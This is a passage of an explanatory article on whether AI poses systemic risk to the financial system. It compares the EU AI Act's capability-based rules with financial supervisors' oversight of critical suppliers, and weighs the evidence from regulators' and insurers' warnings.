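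A single output might cause a financial crisis without any shared technology. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that a fake video could spread widely enough to start a run on a bank, which could then endanger other banks.

### Powerful models and important suppliers

The EU AI Act and financial regulation both aim to prevent systemic risk, but the term means something different in each. The AI Act ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. A model counts as having such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others.

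So a very capable model can fall under these rules even if no bank uses it, and an older, weaker model might escape them even if half of Europe's banks use it to check for fraud. The Commission may consider how many businesses use a model when deciding whether to designate it, but the starting point is what the model can do. Cecchetti and colleagues think that current AI rules, including the Act, concentrate on protecting individuals and may not do enough about systemic risk in the financial sense.

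Financial supervisors look first at firms' dependence on suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in effect since January 2025, requires financial firms to prepare for technology failures and requires most of them to keep a register of outside technology suppliers. According to Adrian, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England have extended their oversight to critical suppliers, including AI and cloud companies. Even a supplier with an unremarkable product can be critical if many banks would struggle without it.

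Rules about capabilities may limit the help a model gives attackers, while oversight of suppliers may reduce the damage from an outage. Some problems are outside the scope of both. The ESRB warns that the registers may miss a supplier's own suppliers and the open-source programs that everyone relies on. If two banks use models that come from different companies but make the same mistakes, a register will show two suppliers and no concentration.

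Supervision can also create the dependence it aims to control. Adrian advises authorities not to favour a small set of approved AI providers, because banks would then rely on the same few. But a small bank may be safer with a well-known provider than with an obscure one it cannot assess. Adrian acknowledges this trade-off but does not say how to balance the two concerns.

### Warnings without a loss

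There seems to be no recorded case of an AI failure that led to thousands of linked insurance claims or a bank's collapse. The ESRB acknowledges that most cyber incidents in finance have stayed within the institution where they began. Its report includes three scenarios, ranging from isolated attacks to disruption of the whole system, but it describes them as hypothetical and gives no probabilities. In the mildest, several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt and the authorities have to intervene at one bank, but the financial system as a whole keeps working.

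The lack of a disaster so far rules out only the most alarming estimates. ChatGPT had been public for about four years by late 2026. If a major shared AI failure had a 50 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of four years without one would be only 6 per cent. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, it would be 66 per cent. The record is weaker evidence than even these figures suggest, because far fewer institutions depended on AI in the first of those years.

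The number of warnings is not strong evidence either, because they overlap. Adrian co-wrote the IMF's June paper and wrote its July article. The IMF's May and June pieces and the ESRB report all use Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a leading example, though the ESRB says that data on how such models perform in the real world are limited. If the authorities have misjudged what Mythos means for banks, they have probably all made the same mistake. Many insurance articles also repeat the same remark by Kalinich.

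Cecchetti and colleagues compared 11 existing features of AI with five sources of systemic risk. Concentration among providers and the use of similar models each contributed to four of the five, while AI's untested legal status contributed to one. They state that these counts don't measure how intense each risk is, so a feature that contributes to two sources could be more dangerous than one that contributes to four.

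Insurers, brokers and supervisors also have reasons to overstate AI risks. An insurer that excludes AI from a standard policy can sell that cover separately, and brokers earn money by arranging it. Supervisors attract more blame for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes. However, supervisors see confidential information about banks, and insurers who exaggerate a risk lose customers to rivals who don't. The ESRB also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, which weakens its own warning.

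The warnings deserve the most weight when they describe a kind of failure that has already happened without AI. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that one supplier's mistake can stop thousands of organisations. Adrian and colleagues cite technical failures in the payment systems of the Bank of England in 2023 and the euro area in 2025, which disrupted important financial markets. An AI provider or an AI-assisted attacker could plausibly cause something similar, but any estimate of how often that will happen, or how much worse it might be, is a guess.

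Supervisors can act on a guess about the risk if the remedy is cheap. Suppose a shared failure would cost $10 billion, and mapping suppliers and rehearsing recovery would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of that failure. This work would pay for itself if the failure's annual chance were otherwise above 1 in 250, and it would also help with ordinary faults. Forcing banks to use a variety of models, some of them less accurate, could cost much more, so the authorities would need better evidence to justify it.

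Insurers could supply some of that evidence by asking every customer which AI models and providers it relies on. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that insurers collect little information of this kind, according to CSIS. With it, an insurer could add up how much it would owe if a particular model failed. Most insurers do not currently know this total, which would measure their exposure but not the probability of a failure.
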